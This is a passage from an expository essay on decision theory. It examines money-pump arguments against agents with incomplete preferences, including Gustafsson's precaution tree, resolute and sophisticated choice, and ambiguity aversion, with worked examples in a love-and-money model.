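For an example of the second kind, suppose an agent that gives up A can then see one of two recruiters. The first offers a choice between A+ and B. The second offers a choice between A− and B+, a music career with eleven units of love that scores 4.4 and 6.6. There is a gap between the two jobs in each pair, so the agent might take either. The first recruiter has the better accounting job and the second has the better music job, so the rule doesn't forbid seeing either recruiter. Giving up A could lead to A+, which the agent prefers to A, or to A−, which it likes less than A, so the rule allows the agent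 to trade or to keep A. If it keeps A, it follows the rule but passes up a sure gain, because it could have gone to the first recruiter and taken A+.

Other methods of looking ahead have the same weakness. Rabinowicz proposed one in 1995 for agents that face ties. The agent splits the problem into several, one for each way of breaking the tie, solves them separately and chooses the best solution. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow both this method and Bradley's rule of strong maximality and still fail to be opportunistic. Bradley's rule discards every option that the agent likes less than another, along with any option that it finds equal to a discarded one.

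### When the agent doesn't know the next offer

Suppose now that an agent will get one more offer if it trades A for B. The offer will be A+ with probability p and A− otherwise, and the agent can refuse it and keep B. The calculations for this case are illustrations in the love-and-money model, not published findings.

As before, a gamble's score comes from the average love and money it would bring. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the dominant tradition likewise represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and values a gamble at its expected value. The precautionary rule applies unchanged to gambles, because Gustafsson defines an allowed outcome as the prospect of a plan, and a prospect can be a probability distribution over final outcomes.

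An agent that has traded A for B has four plans. All of them are allowed, since every later choice is across a gap.

| Plan after trading A for B | Average (love, money) | First weighing | Second weighing | Compared with A (6 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take whatever comes | (0, 9 + 2p) | 5.4 + 1.2p | 3.6 + 0.8p | Worse if p is below 0.5, better if above |
| Take A+, refuse A− | (10 − 10p, 11p) | 4 + 2.6p | 6 − 1.6p | Gap if p is below about 0.77, better if above |
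| Refuse A+, take A− | (10p, 9 − 9p) | 5.4 − 1.4p | 3.6 + 2.4p | Worse if p is at most 1/6, gap if above |
| Keep B regardless | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 | Gap |

When p is below one half, an agent that takes whatever comes can expect less than ten units of money, which is worse than A. None of the four plans is better than A, so the precautionary rule forbids the trade. When p is above one half, taking whatever comes is better than A and no plan is worse, so the rule requires the trade. When p is exactly one half, the agent is indifferent between A and taking whatever comes, and the rule allows either choice.

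The plan of taking A+ if it comes and otherwise keeping B carries a risk, even though it can never end in A−. An agent that doesn't get the rise ends up as a musician, which the first weighing counts as a drop from 6 to 4. A critic who sees the plan as a riskless chance of a rise overlooks this drop. The plan makes up for it only if 4 + 2.6p is at least 6, so p must be at least 2/2.6, or about 0.77. When p is 0.4, for example, the rule forbids the trade. The plan the agent gives up then scores 5.04 on the first weighing and 5.36 on the second, and the agent has a gap between that plan and A.

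Tossing coins at the second choice wouldn't help either. Let u be the probability of ending with A+ and v the probability of ending with A−, with B making up the rest. The plan matches A under the first weighing only if 2.6u + 1.4v is at least 2, and under the second only if 1.6u + 2.4v is at most 2. Multiplying the first inequality by 2.4 and the second by 1.4, then subtracting, gives 4u ≥ 2. So u must be at least one half, but it can't exceed p. In this example, then, the rule forbids the trade only when no plan, randomized or not, is better than A.

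Between one half and 0.77, the rule requires the trade even though an agent that plans to keep B if offered A− has a preferential gap between that plan and A. The case for trading depends on a different plan, in which the agent takes A− when it is unlucky and does well enough on average to make up for it.

Someone might object to these calculations because the plan of taking A+ and refusing A− never turns out worse than A. If A+ comes, the agent gets something it prefers to A, and if A− comes, it keeps B, and it doesn't prefer A to B. On this view, the agent should prefer the plan however small p is, so declining would nearly always mean giving up something it strictly prefers.

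Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the principle behind this thought can't be right. They call it Strict Statewise Maximality. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first sometimes gives a result the agent prefers and never gives a result it likes less. They consider three gambles on a draw with three equally likely results:

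| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 gives A+ where G2 gives A, and the agent has gaps between the two gambles' other results, so the principle ranks G1 above G2. In the same way, it ranks G2 above G3 and G3 above G1, which is a cycle. The two-weighing method avoids this cycle because each gamble gives the same three careers with the same chances. All three gambles therefore score about 5.53 on one weighing and 4.8 on the other, and the agent is indifferent among them.

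Francis and Gustafsson also show that an agent can turn down a gamble it should prefer without turning down any result it prefers. Suppose you will become a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. Someone offers to swap the two and add a dollar to your salary either way. If you have no preference between the careers, and an extra dollar wouldn't change that, then you won't prefer the new gamble's result to the old one's, however the coin lands. Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should still prefer the new gamble, because it gives you the same chance of each career plus a dollar. An agent that refused because it could foresee no result it preferred would give up the dollar and get nothing in return.

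This way of valuing gambles is controversial. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* defends the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. This principle can conflict with independence, roughly the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The paper proves that they do conflict if the agent has gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it recommends giving up independence.

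Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle instead. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of getting either a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days or one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both goods linearly would prefer the first job to the gamble, even if she didn't prefer it to either of the other two jobs.

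The verdicts on the uncertain trade don't depend on who is right about this. Any of the four plans that is better than A includes a chance of A+, which the agent prefers to A, and any that is worse than A includes a chance of A−.

The precautionary rule still gives the agent only limited protection, because it doesn't tell the agent what to do after the trade. Suppose p is 0.55. The rule requires the agent to trade A for B, but then the agent may refuse A+ if it comes and take A− if that comes instead. This plan scores about 4.6 under one weighing and 4.9 under the other, while taking A+ and refusing A− would have scored about 5.4 and 5.1. By settling each gap in its preferences separately, the agent has followed a plan that is worse under both weighings than another available plan, and it has done so after accepting the trade rather than declining it.

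## When caution makes the agent pay for something it could have kept

In the single-souring tree, the precautionary agent can stay safe by keeping A and stopping there. It has no safe option in a tree that Peter Hammond described in 1988, which Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump. The agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between A and B−, and the other leads to a choice between B and A−.

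Whichever way the agent goes, it may end up with a soured version of something it turned down at the start, so the precautionary rule gives no guidance. If the agent tosses a coin for every choice, it has an equal chance of getting each of the four careers. It then averages 4.75 units each of love and money, which scores 4.75 under both weighings. If it tossed a coin only for the first choice and then always refused the soured career, it would average five units of each and score 5 under both.

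But nothing in this tree forces the agent to accept a soured career, since it can take A after going one way and B after going the other. Gustafsson grants that a further requirement on conduct, compatible with the agent's preferences, might block a non-forcing pump like this one. A critic of preference gaps therefore needs a tree in which the agent loses because it is careful.

### The precaution tree

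In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, one at a time. The offers stop once it accepts one.

1. A− for A.
2. A−− for A.
3. B for A.
4. B− for A.

The agent knows all this in advance. If it refuses all four offers, it keeps A, the accounting career with ten units of money. We can work out what a precautionary agent does by starting with the last offer.

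At the fourth offer, A scores 6 and 4 under the two weighings, and B− scores 3.6 and 5.4. Neither option scores higher under both, so the agent has a preferential gap between them and may choose either.

At the third offer, the agent can take B, or refuse and later end up with A or B−. It prefers B to B− and doesn't prefer A to B. Refusing has a possible downside and no upside, so the precautionary rule requires it to take B.

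At the second offer, the agent predicts that it would take B if it went on. So it is choosing between A−−, which scores 4.8 and 3.2, and B, which scores 4 and 6. There is another gap between these options, so the agent may accept or refuse.

At the first offer, the agent can take A− or go on and get either A−− or B. It prefers A− to A−−, and it doesn't prefer B to A−, since B scores only 4 under the first weighing and A− scores 5.4. So the rule requires it to take A−.

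So the agent swaps accounting at ten units of money for accounting at nine and gets nothing in return. Its score falls from 6 to 5.4 under the first weighing and from 4 to 3.6 under the second.

This objection is more serious than the complaint about missed opportunities. In the single-souring tree, the agent declined a trade that its preferences permitted but did not require. Here it accepts a trade that it would certainly refuse if that were the only offer. Being more careful wouldn't help, because the careful choice is what leads to the loss. Given the rule, the pump is forcing, since the agent makes only one choice and the rule determines it.

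### Why A drops out of the agent's predictions

When the agent receives the first offer, it doesn't compare A− with A, even though it could keep A by refusing four times. It expects caution to make it take B at the third offer, so A isn't among the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose instead that the agent follows the rule at the first two offers but considers itself free to refuse the third. If it refuses A−− at the second offer, it could now end up with A, B or B−. It prefers A to A−− and doesn't prefer A−− to B or B−, so the rule requires it to refuse A−−. By the same reasoning, it must refuse A− at the first offer. It ends up with A, B or B−, none of which is worse than A. The only remaining danger is that it might turn down B and then take B−.

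Being cautious at the third offer protects the agent from the risk of losing a unit of love. But it also removes the agent's only way to get A, so the agent is certain to lose a unit of money at the start.

The caution at the first offer also makes sense, because the agent expects that if it went on, it might accept A−− and lose two units instead of one. Although each application of the rule prevents a possible loss, the combined effect is that the agent is certain to lose something.

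The agent in effect settles for A− to avoid its own later choices. The offer of A−− is dangerous only because the agent can't rule out accepting it, and it might accept only because it no longer expects to keep A. A myopic agent would refuse the first two offers because it would compare each with the A it holds. It might then take B or B−, but it could never end up with A− in this tree.

An agent that used only one of the two weighings would also refuse to pay. Under the first weighing, A scores higher than anything on offer, so the agent would refuse all four offers. Under the second, B scores highest, so it would refuse the first two offers and accept the third. Under either weighing, then, it is better to refuse the first offer if the agent can count on using the same weighing throughout. The agent with gaps pays because it can't count on using the same weighing at later offers.

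The agent's attitude to risk doesn't explain the payment. If the agent treats its choice at the fourth offer as a gamble, the calculation is the same as in the single-souring tree with the careers reversed. It then prefers to take B at the third offer only if its chance of keeping A is at most one in six.

The first offer is similar. Suppose the agent is sure it would take B at the third offer, and thinks it would accept A−− at the second with probability s. Going on scores 4 + 0.8s and 6 − 2.8s, and A− scores 5.4 and 3.6. The agent prefers to pay only if s is at least six in seven. At lower probabilities, it pays only because the precautionary rule requires it to.

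### How much the agent can lose

The agent can lose more than one unit, because the exploiter chooses the offers. The second offer must have a gap with B, because otherwise the agent would refuse it and the rule would leave the agent free to go on from the first offer. If B is ten units of love, the second offer must therefore be more than about 6.7 units of money. The exploiter could still make the first offer 6.8 and the second 6.7, and the agent would give up almost a third of its money.

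The exploiter can do even better by making the music careers worse. If they provide 6.8 units of love in the third offer and 6.7 in the fourth, the accounting careers in the first two offers need to pay only 4.7 and 4.6 units of money. The agent then gives up more than half its money at the first offer.

Gustafsson describes a ruinous version of the tree. It begins with a choice between paying the exploiter a large sum to go away and facing a long series of precaution trees with gradually smaller payments. He assumes that small differences in money don't close the gaps, and builds the series backwards from the end. He gives no figures, so the example here uses the love-and-money model. The agent again starts with ten units of money and receives up to eight offers, which stop once it accepts one.

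| Offer | Career offered | First weighing | Second weighing | If the agent got this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounting, 2.3 units of money | 1.38 | 0.92 | Must accept |
| 2 | Accounting, 2.25 units of money | 1.35 | 0.90 | May accept or refuse |
| 3 | Music, 3.3 units of love | 1.32 | 1.98 | Must accept |
| 4 | Music, 3.2 units of love | 1.28 | 1.92 | May accept or refuse |
| 5 | Accounting, 4.7 units of money | 2.82 | 1.88 | Must accept |
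| 6 | Accounting, 4.6 units of money | 2.76 | 1.84 | May accept or refuse |
| 7 | Music, 6.8 units of love | 2.72 | 4.08 | Must accept |
| 8 | Music, 6.7 units of love | 2.68 | 4.02 | May accept or refuse |
| None accepted | Accounting, 10 units of money | 6 | 4 | |

The last four offers form the precaution tree just described, so an agent that reached the fifth offer would accept 4.7 units of money. At the fourth offer, it would have a preferential gap between that outcome and music with 3.2 units of love. At the third, it would therefore take the slightly better music career to be safe. Because the agent predicts this, it doesn't expect to reach the later offers, and the first two offers work as before. The agent accepts 2.3 units of money when it could have refused every offer and kept ten units.

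The agent pays the larger amount now to avoid the series because it doesn't expect to reach the smaller payment later in it, just as it didn't expect to keep A in the four-offer tree.

A longer series of offers can take more of the agent's money. In this model, the agent has a gap between m units of money and l units of love when m is between two-thirds of l and one and a half times l. Only the ratio matters, so the exploiter can repeat the pattern at lower and lower levels, each time reducing the money to a little over four-ninths of what it was. The agent would pay a large part of its wealth at the first offer, even though no later trade had taken place.

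The exploiter doesn't need to ask for money, since a souring can worsen anything the agent cares about. When a good can't be divided finely enough for a small souring, Gustafsson suggests using a chance of a penalty instead. The exploiter then gains only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

### Choices the agent could reach only by being irrational

Solving the tree backwards raises a difficulty because it relies on predictions about what the agent would do at the second, third and fourth offers. The agent can reach those offers only by refusing the first, which is irrational according to the solution. It isn't obvious that an agent that had just chosen irrationally would choose rationally afterwards, or would trust itself to.

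Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption of backward induction implausible. They point out that the worry doesn't apply to "BI-terminating" decision problems, in which backward induction always recommends an option that leads to no further choices. The forcing pump against the job candidate with cyclic preferences is BI-terminating, because the candidate should accept whichever offer is available, and accepting ends the decision problem.

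The precaution tree is not BI-terminating, because the agent may refuse the second offer and go on to the third. Gustafsson therefore gives a longer argument. He assumes that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting its own rationality, only at choices it can reach without having been irrational. He then rules out the later offers one at a time.

1. Suppose the agent could reach the fourth offer without an irrational choice. It would then be rational there and might choose either A or B−. Knowing this, it would be irrational to refuse B at the third offer. But the agent has to refuse B to reach the fourth offer, so the supposition is false.
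2. Suppose it could reach the third offer without an irrational choice. Since it can't reach the fourth in this way, refusing B must be irrational, and the agent would take B. At the second offer, it might therefore choose either A−− or B. That makes it irrational to refuse A− at the first offer, which the agent must do to reach the third. This supposition is false too.
3. Suppose it could reach the second offer without an irrational choice. Since it can't reach the third in this way, refusing A−− must be irrational, and the agent would accept it. The first offer is then a choice between A− and A−−, and the agent prefers A−. Refusing A− is again irrational, so the agent can't reach even the second offer without an irrational choice.

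Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational. The argument considers each later choice only on the assumption that the agent has made no mistakes before it, so it doesn't rely on the agent choosing rationally after a mistake. The same method works for the series of eight offers.

This deals with a technical objection that the economist Ken Binmore raised against backward induction in 1987, but it doesn't make the rule itself more plausible. The first two steps both depend on the agent being cautious when it can't predict which side of a gap it will choose.

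### The premises that carry the result

Gustafsson lists ten premises for the whole argument that rational preferences are complete. The table groups them by what they contribute.

| Premises | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Preference gaps survive some souring, and do so on both sides | They supply the gaps that the tree needs |
| The four offers are possible | The agent could face this tree |
| Backward induction holds at choices the agent can reach without irrationality | The agent takes its later choices into account |
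| Separability | After refusing B, the agent may still take B− |
| The losing sequence is irrational, an irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, and later choices don't change the status of earlier ones | Together with separability, they yield the requirement of caution |
| A rational agent doesn't pay for what it could knowingly have kept for free | Taking A− is a failure of rationality |
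| Rational preferences don't force an agent into such a failure | The fault lies in the preferences |

Anyone who accepts the precautionary rule directly can drop the three premises in the fifth row. This shortens the argument but doesn't make it easier to defend, because the rule itself becomes a premise.

The premises about gaps are fairly safe, and the love-and-money model satisfies them automatically. They may fail for a gap between existing and never existing, since it is hard to see how anyone could make never existing slightly worse. Gustafsson excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from some decision the agent might face.

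An agent could question whether the tree is possible by describing its outcomes more finely. It might say that accounting after turning down music is a different outcome from accounting when music was never on offer, and that it cares about the difference. Gustafsson, replying to a similar defence of cyclic preferences, argues that an agent may care about a real difference between two outcomes, such as having been a coward in one of them, but not merely about which alternatives were available. He treats two descriptions as the same outcome if they differ only in a way the agent is rationally required to be indifferent to. So this defence succeeds only if the agent may care about its earlier refusals for their own sake, and separability raises much the same question.

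Separability matters most at the fourth offer. Suppose that refusing B gave the agent a decisive reason not to take B− afterwards. It would then keep A at the fourth offer, so it would have a gap between A and B at the third. Going on from the second offer would lead to A or B, so the precautionary rule would require the agent to refuse A−−. For the same reason, the agent would have to refuse A− at the first offer. It would end up with A or B and lose nothing. This single exception to separability would therefore make the rule forbid a losing trade that it otherwise requires, even though an agent that makes that trade never reaches the fourth offer.

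*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online essay about the same book's argument against cyclic preferences, objects that Gustafsson seems to assume that agents have no memory. But separability allows an agent in the precaution tree to remember that it turned down B, and requires only that this memory not make it irrational to take B− now. Still, the essay is right that the assumption matters a great deal, since the agent could use its memory to protect itself if rationality allowed past refusals to count.

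If the agent instead gives up caution but keeps separability, it can avoid a loss in this tree, though it may still incur one. Suppose it may go on whenever doing so could lead to something no worse than what it can have now. It may then refuse B at the third offer, and may refuse the first two offers as well. But it may also make mistakes, such as taking A−− or turning down B and then taking B−.

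In the precaution tree, therefore, strict preferences and foresight compel an agent with gaps to lose only when combined with a rule for choices that the agent can't predict. A defender of gaps who recommends that rule to protect the agent in the single-souring tree has to accept the payment in the precaution tree or explain why the rule doesn't apply there.

### Payments by agents without gaps

Gustafsson also applies the precaution tree to some agents whose preferences have no gaps. Suppose someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston. She is also indifferent between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs a dollar, although she prefers the free Boston trip to the one-dollar one. Her preferences are complete, since every pair of trips is ranked or tied, but they are not transitive. Gustafsson points out that the pump still works if indifferences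 like hers replace the gaps in the precaution tree.

The agent is therefore exploitable in this tree because its preferences are insensitive to small changes, whether it calls that insensitivity a gap or indifference. Replacing the gaps with ties would not protect the agent if the ties were equally insensitive.

Agents who are averse to ambiguity also pay to avoid their own later choices. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) considers people who would rather bet on red from an urn they know to be half red than on either colour from an urn whose contents they don't know. Its argument concerns agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Some theories instead treat aversion to ambiguity as a form of incompleteness, and for agents of that kind the paper refers to the 2022 book and to a later paper in *Theory and Decision*,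 *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*.

They show that, under fairly weak assumptions, such an agent will prefer some bet X to another bet Y now, but will no longer prefer X once it learns the answer to a certain question, whatever the answer is. Suppose it holds X−, a slightly worse version of X. It can either swap X− for X−−, which is slightly worse still, or learn the answer and then choose between X− and Y. It knows that after learning the answer it would choose Y, which it now likes less than X−−. So it swaps X− for X−−, although it could have kept X− by refusing every trade.

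The agent in the precaution tree is in an easier position than the ambiguity-averse agent, which can keep X− only by refusing Y when it strictly prefers Y. The precaution-tree agent's preferences never change, and it can refuse all four offers without turning down anything it prefers to A.

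## Whether forgone value counts as a defect in the agent

An agent that pays for A− in the precaution tree has lost something, while an agent that keeps A in the single-souring tree has only turned something down. Critics of preference gaps often treat both as signs that something is wrong with the agent, but they need different arguments, because an agent can miss out in ways that differ in seriousness:

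- **Forced sure loss.** The agent ends up with something it likes less than what it could have kept by refusing every offer, and it had to go along at every step.
- **Permitted sure loss.** The agent ends up worse off in the same way, but it could have stopped without going against its preferences.
- **Forgone sure gain.** The agent could certainly have reached an outcome that it strictly prefers to the one it has.
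- **Forgone acceptable alternative.** The agent could have reached an outcome that it likes neither more nor less than the one it has, and to which it isn't indifferent.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if it never suffers a forced sure loss, and opportunistic if it never suffers a permitted sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. An agent that is both is "invulnerable", but it may still forgo acceptable alternatives all the time.

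| Tree and conduct | Ends with | Most serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single-souring, keeps A | A | Forgone acceptable alternative (B) |
| Single-souring, makes both trades | A− | Permitted sure loss |
| Single-sweetening, keeps A | A | Forgone sure gain (A+) |
| Precaution tree, refuses all four offers | A | Forgone acceptable alternative (B) |
| Precaution tree, follows the precautionary rule | A− | Forced sure loss, if the rule is binding |

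The last entry depends on what counts as a forced loss. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* counts a loss as forced only if the agent's preferences compel it, and in the precaution tree they don't. Gustafsson counts a loss as forced if rationality requires it, and he thinks rationality requires caution. The two can therefore disagree about whether an agent with incomplete preferences is exploitable while agreeing about what a cautious one would do.

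Forgoing an acceptable alternative can't be a defect by itself, because the agent does so in any choice between A and B. A critic might answer that the preferences are at fault, since every choice across a gap brings a loss under one of the agent's own weighings. But an agent with an exact exchange rate also gives up ten units of love when it chooses accounting. That agent differs only in having a settled view about whether the money makes up for the love, and the critic would have to show that a rational agent must always have such a view.

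### How harmless refusals can add up

Several forgone alternatives can still add up to a forgone sure gain. Suppose the agent in the love-and-money model faces two single-souring trees in a row and keeps what it gets from both, so the goods add up. The first tree is the familiar one. In the second, the agent starts with C, eight units of love. It can trade C for D, nine units of money, and then trade D for C−, seven units of love.

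C scores 3.2 and 4.8 under the two weighings, D scores 5.4 and 3.6, and C− scores 2.8 and 4.2. D has a gap with both C and C−, so the precautionary rule requires the agent to keep C, as it requires the agent to keep A in the first tree. The agent finishes with eight units of love and ten of money, which scores 9.2 and 8.8. If it had made only the first trade in each tree, it would have had ten units of love and nine of money, which scores 9.4 and 9.6.

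Knowing about both trees in advance doesn't help the agent. It predicts that it will keep C in the second tree whatever happens in the first, so trading A away can lead only to 18 units of love, or to 8 units of love and 9 of money. The second outcome is worse than what it gets by keeping A, and the first is not better, so the rule still requires it to keep A.

No single exchange rate between money and love justifies both refusals. Keeping A is right only if a unit of money is worth at least as much as a unit of love, and keeping C is right only if a unit of love is worth at least an eighth more than a unit of money. An agent that chose freely between A and B, and then between C and D, could make the same mistake, but an agent that follows the precautionary rule has to make it.

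This is a stronger objection to declining than the complaint about B alone, because the agent strictly prefers what it has given up. But the objection depends on the goods from the two trees adding up. If the trees concerned unrelated matters that the agent could not combine, there would be no forgone total for it to prefer.

### The case against paying

Gustafsson's case against agents with gaps rests on his Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem it faces and has only one available plan on which it refuses every offer. If that plan would leave it with X, and it prefers X to a souring of X, then a rational agent doesn't follow a plan that leaves it with the souring. This rules out paying for A− in the precaution tree and making both trades in the single-souring tree.

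The principle allows an agent to decline trades. An agent that keeps A has declined every offer, so it complies even in the single-sweetening tree, where it passes up A+. A critic who wants to condemn that refusal needs a broader principle, one that prohibits ending up with less than one could have had.

Gustafsson deliberately avoids the broader principle. He considers a tree in which the job candidate, who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, first chooses among three branches. These lead to choices between A− and B, between B− and C, and between C− and A. The candidate will take the soured contract on any branch, although another branch offers the same contract unsoured. Gustafsson doesn't regard this as exploitation, because a candidate who starts with A may end up with C−, which they prefer to A, and the exploiter has to give up a different contract to get the payment.

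He adds that, under the broader principle, clearly rational preferences would count as irrational in some problems with an infinite series of trades. The same difficulty arises in a simpler case, where you may name any whole number and receive that many dollars, because you could always have named a larger one. A critic can avoid this by applying the principle only to problems with finitely many outcomes. It then counts against passing up A+ in the single-sweetening tree and refusing both trades in the pair of trees, but not against keeping A in a single-souring tree on its own.

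Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), reports that Edward McClennen used the losses of sophisticated agents as an argument for "resolute" choice. A resolute agent considers all the outcomes it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows the path that leads there. On McClennen's account, it isn't tempted to leave the path, because adopting the plan changes how it later evaluates its options. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences might plan to make two trades and refuse a third. It would have favoured the third trade beforehand, but once it has carried out the first part of the plan, it considers only the refusal worth choosing.

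In the precaution tree, a resolute agent could aim for A or for B and pay nothing either way. In the pair of trees, it could plan to trade once in each. But in a single-souring tree on its own, it would end up with A or B, and it has no preference between them. McClennen's argument therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid the payment and to coordinate its refusals, but no reason to regret keeping A.

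A small amount of resoluteness may not be enough. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's successive selves. A plan is dominated if another plan would never give a worse result and would sometimes give a better one. If each self promises only to choose moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, the agent will never fall for a money pump. It may still follow a dominated plan, because moves from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one. The two refusals combine in this way, since keeping A belongs to an undominated plan that ends with 19 units of money and keeping C belongs to one that ends with 18 units of love.

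### Complete preferences don't end the payments

Gaps in an agent's preferences are not the only cause of payments like the one in the precaution tree. The ambiguity-averse agent that Elga and Gustafsson described in January 2026 has complete preferences, and it still pays to avoid learning the answer to a question.

Their proof shows how to find the question. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, another contains them in unknown proportions, and someone will draw a ball from each. The agent would rather bet on either colour from the first urn than on the same colour from the second. In this case, the question is whether the two balls have the same colour.

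If the balls drawn from the two urns match in colour, the two bets on red pay the same, and so do the two bets on black, so the agent no longer prefers the known urn for either colour. If they don't match, a bet on red from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn wins, and the other two bets also win together. The agent then either stops preferring the known urn for red, or still prefers it and so must prefer the unknown urn for black. Therefore, there is some colour for which the agent prefers the known urn now but will stop preferring it whether or not the balls match.

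The agent can predict this change and pays to prevent it. An agent that doesn't look ahead also loses. It can start with a slightly improved bet on the unknown urn, swap it for the bet on the known urn, and then, after hearing the answer, swap that for the unimproved bet on the unknown urn.

The result covers agents that would pay something to avoid ambiguity, but not those that use ambiguity only to break exact ties. Elga and Gustafsson present it as a reply to Daniel Ellsberg, who denied that ambiguity aversion amounts to "throwing away utility". They acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from such payments must also show that agents with suitable preferences avoid them, and answer the many objections to that inference.

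The result supports the view that paying to escape one's own later choices is a fault in any agent, but it weakens the case for blaming gaps in preferences in particular. An agent with complete preferences that was still averse to ambiguity would also pay, so completeness protects an agent only in combination with other axioms.

### Whether the better plan was available

Jaffray gives another example of a sophisticated agent that settles for less, shown here with illustrative amounts. A ball is drawn from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can take a bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Or it can wait for the coin to land and then choose between two other bets. After heads, one pays $100 if the ball is red, and the other pays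 $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

Waiting and then betting on black after heads or yellow after tails always pays a dollar more than the first bet. But an agent that is averse enough to ambiguity knows it will bet on red once the coin has landed, because red is the only color whose chance it knows. Waiting therefore gives it a one-in-three chance of $100. The first bet gives it the same chance plus a dollar, because the coin evens out the unknown proportions of black and yellow, so the agent takes the first bet.

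Jaffray describes the better plan as infeasible in practice, since the agent foresees that it wouldn't carry it out. The same idea can be used to defend agents that pay. Rabinowicz recommends "wise choice", in which the agent counts a plan as feasible only if it expects to follow the plan after adopting it, and then chooses among the feasible plans. A resolute agent has more feasible plans, but an agent that isn't resolute hasn't made a mistake by choosing the best plan it can rely on itself to follow.

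Gustafsson agrees that the first choice may be rational. He objects to the structure of the preferences, because it prevents the agent from securing the better plan. This is convincing for the job candidate, who could keep A only by refusing C at the last offer, despite strictly preferring C.

The defence that a plan was out of reach is less convincing for an agent with gaps in its preferences, because those preferences may not have pulled it away from the plan. In the precaution tree, the agent could refuse all four offers without going against any preference. The precautionary rule, together with the agent's inability to tell which side of a gap it will choose, prevents it from doing so.

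### Rationality one choice at a time

Rabinowicz accepts that an exploiter can take money even from agents with foresight, but denies that this alone shows their preferences to be irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. Someone may have good grounds for cyclic preferences when options differ in several respects, and it would be too extreme to disregard those grounds entirely. Gaps seem at least as easy to defend this way, because having no exact exchange rate between love and money may be a reasonable response to what the two careers offer.

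He compares exploitable preferences with exploitable beliefs. Suppose a woman fears that someone will brainwash her into undue scepticism about a hypothesis. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow she will give it a probability of one half. Supposing that this happens, she now thinks the hypothesis has a probability of three quarters. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair:

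1. A bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she does become sceptical.
2. A bet that costs 15 and pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if she doesn't become sceptical.

If she becomes sceptical, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for 10, which she will then consider fair. She gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, for a net loss of 1. If she doesn't become sceptical, she gets the refund but still loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. Foreseeing this doesn't prevent the loss if the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will make the last offer whatever she does today. But she has good reason to distrust her future judgment, and her present beliefs don't seem irrational.

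Rabinowicz anticipates the objection that an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't expect its preferences to deteriorate. An agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't either. He also argues that rationality is a local requirement, which applies to each decision in light of the agent's beliefs and values at the time. Self-control over time is a useful ability that people have to different degrees and can improve with practice, but a rational agent may lack it.

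He illustrates this with a married couple who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can charge the wife to swap x for y, then the husband to swap y for z, then the wife to swap z for x. The couple ends up poorer, although neither has cyclic preferences or has chosen irrationally.

This comparison fits agents with gaps less well. The husband and wife want different things, but the agent in the precaution tree has the same preferences throughout, including a preference for A over A−. Jaffray notes that the successive selves of one person share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should help them cooperate. If these selves agree completely about what is better and still pay, the agent has good reason to improve its coordination. Rabinowicz could accept this, since he considers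 resoluteness desirable and denies only that rationality requires it.

### Giving up completeness or giving up independence

In 1988, the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published an exchange about which axiom of expected utility theory it would do less harm to abandon. Many theorists had given up independence to accommodate the choices people make in problems devised by Allais and Ellsberg. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued instead for giving up ordering, the axiom that requires a complete ranking.

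According to Elga and Gustafsson's summary, Seidenfeld's result concerns agents that rank all their options but violate independence because they are averse to ambiguity. If these agents look ahead, they can make a sequence of choices that gives them a lottery they initially considered worse than something they could have guaranteed. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, Seidenfeld argued that one way of giving up ordering, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, doesn't lead to this kind of incoherence.

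Levi's rule, as Seidenfeld explains it in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, allows an agent to choose any option that is best under at least one of the combinations of probabilities and utilities it accepts. Offered A, A− and B together, the agent in the love-and-money model may take A or B but not A−. The rule can also exclude options that pairwise comparison allows. A mixed job with 4.9 units of each good has a gap with A and a gap with B, but under every weighing between the agent's two, A or B scores at least 5, so Levi's rule excludes the mixed job when all three are on offer.

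McClennen took the opposite view and preferred to give up independence. His resolute agent avoids the problem in Seidenfeld's result because it keeps to its original plan and so never ends up with the inferior lottery.

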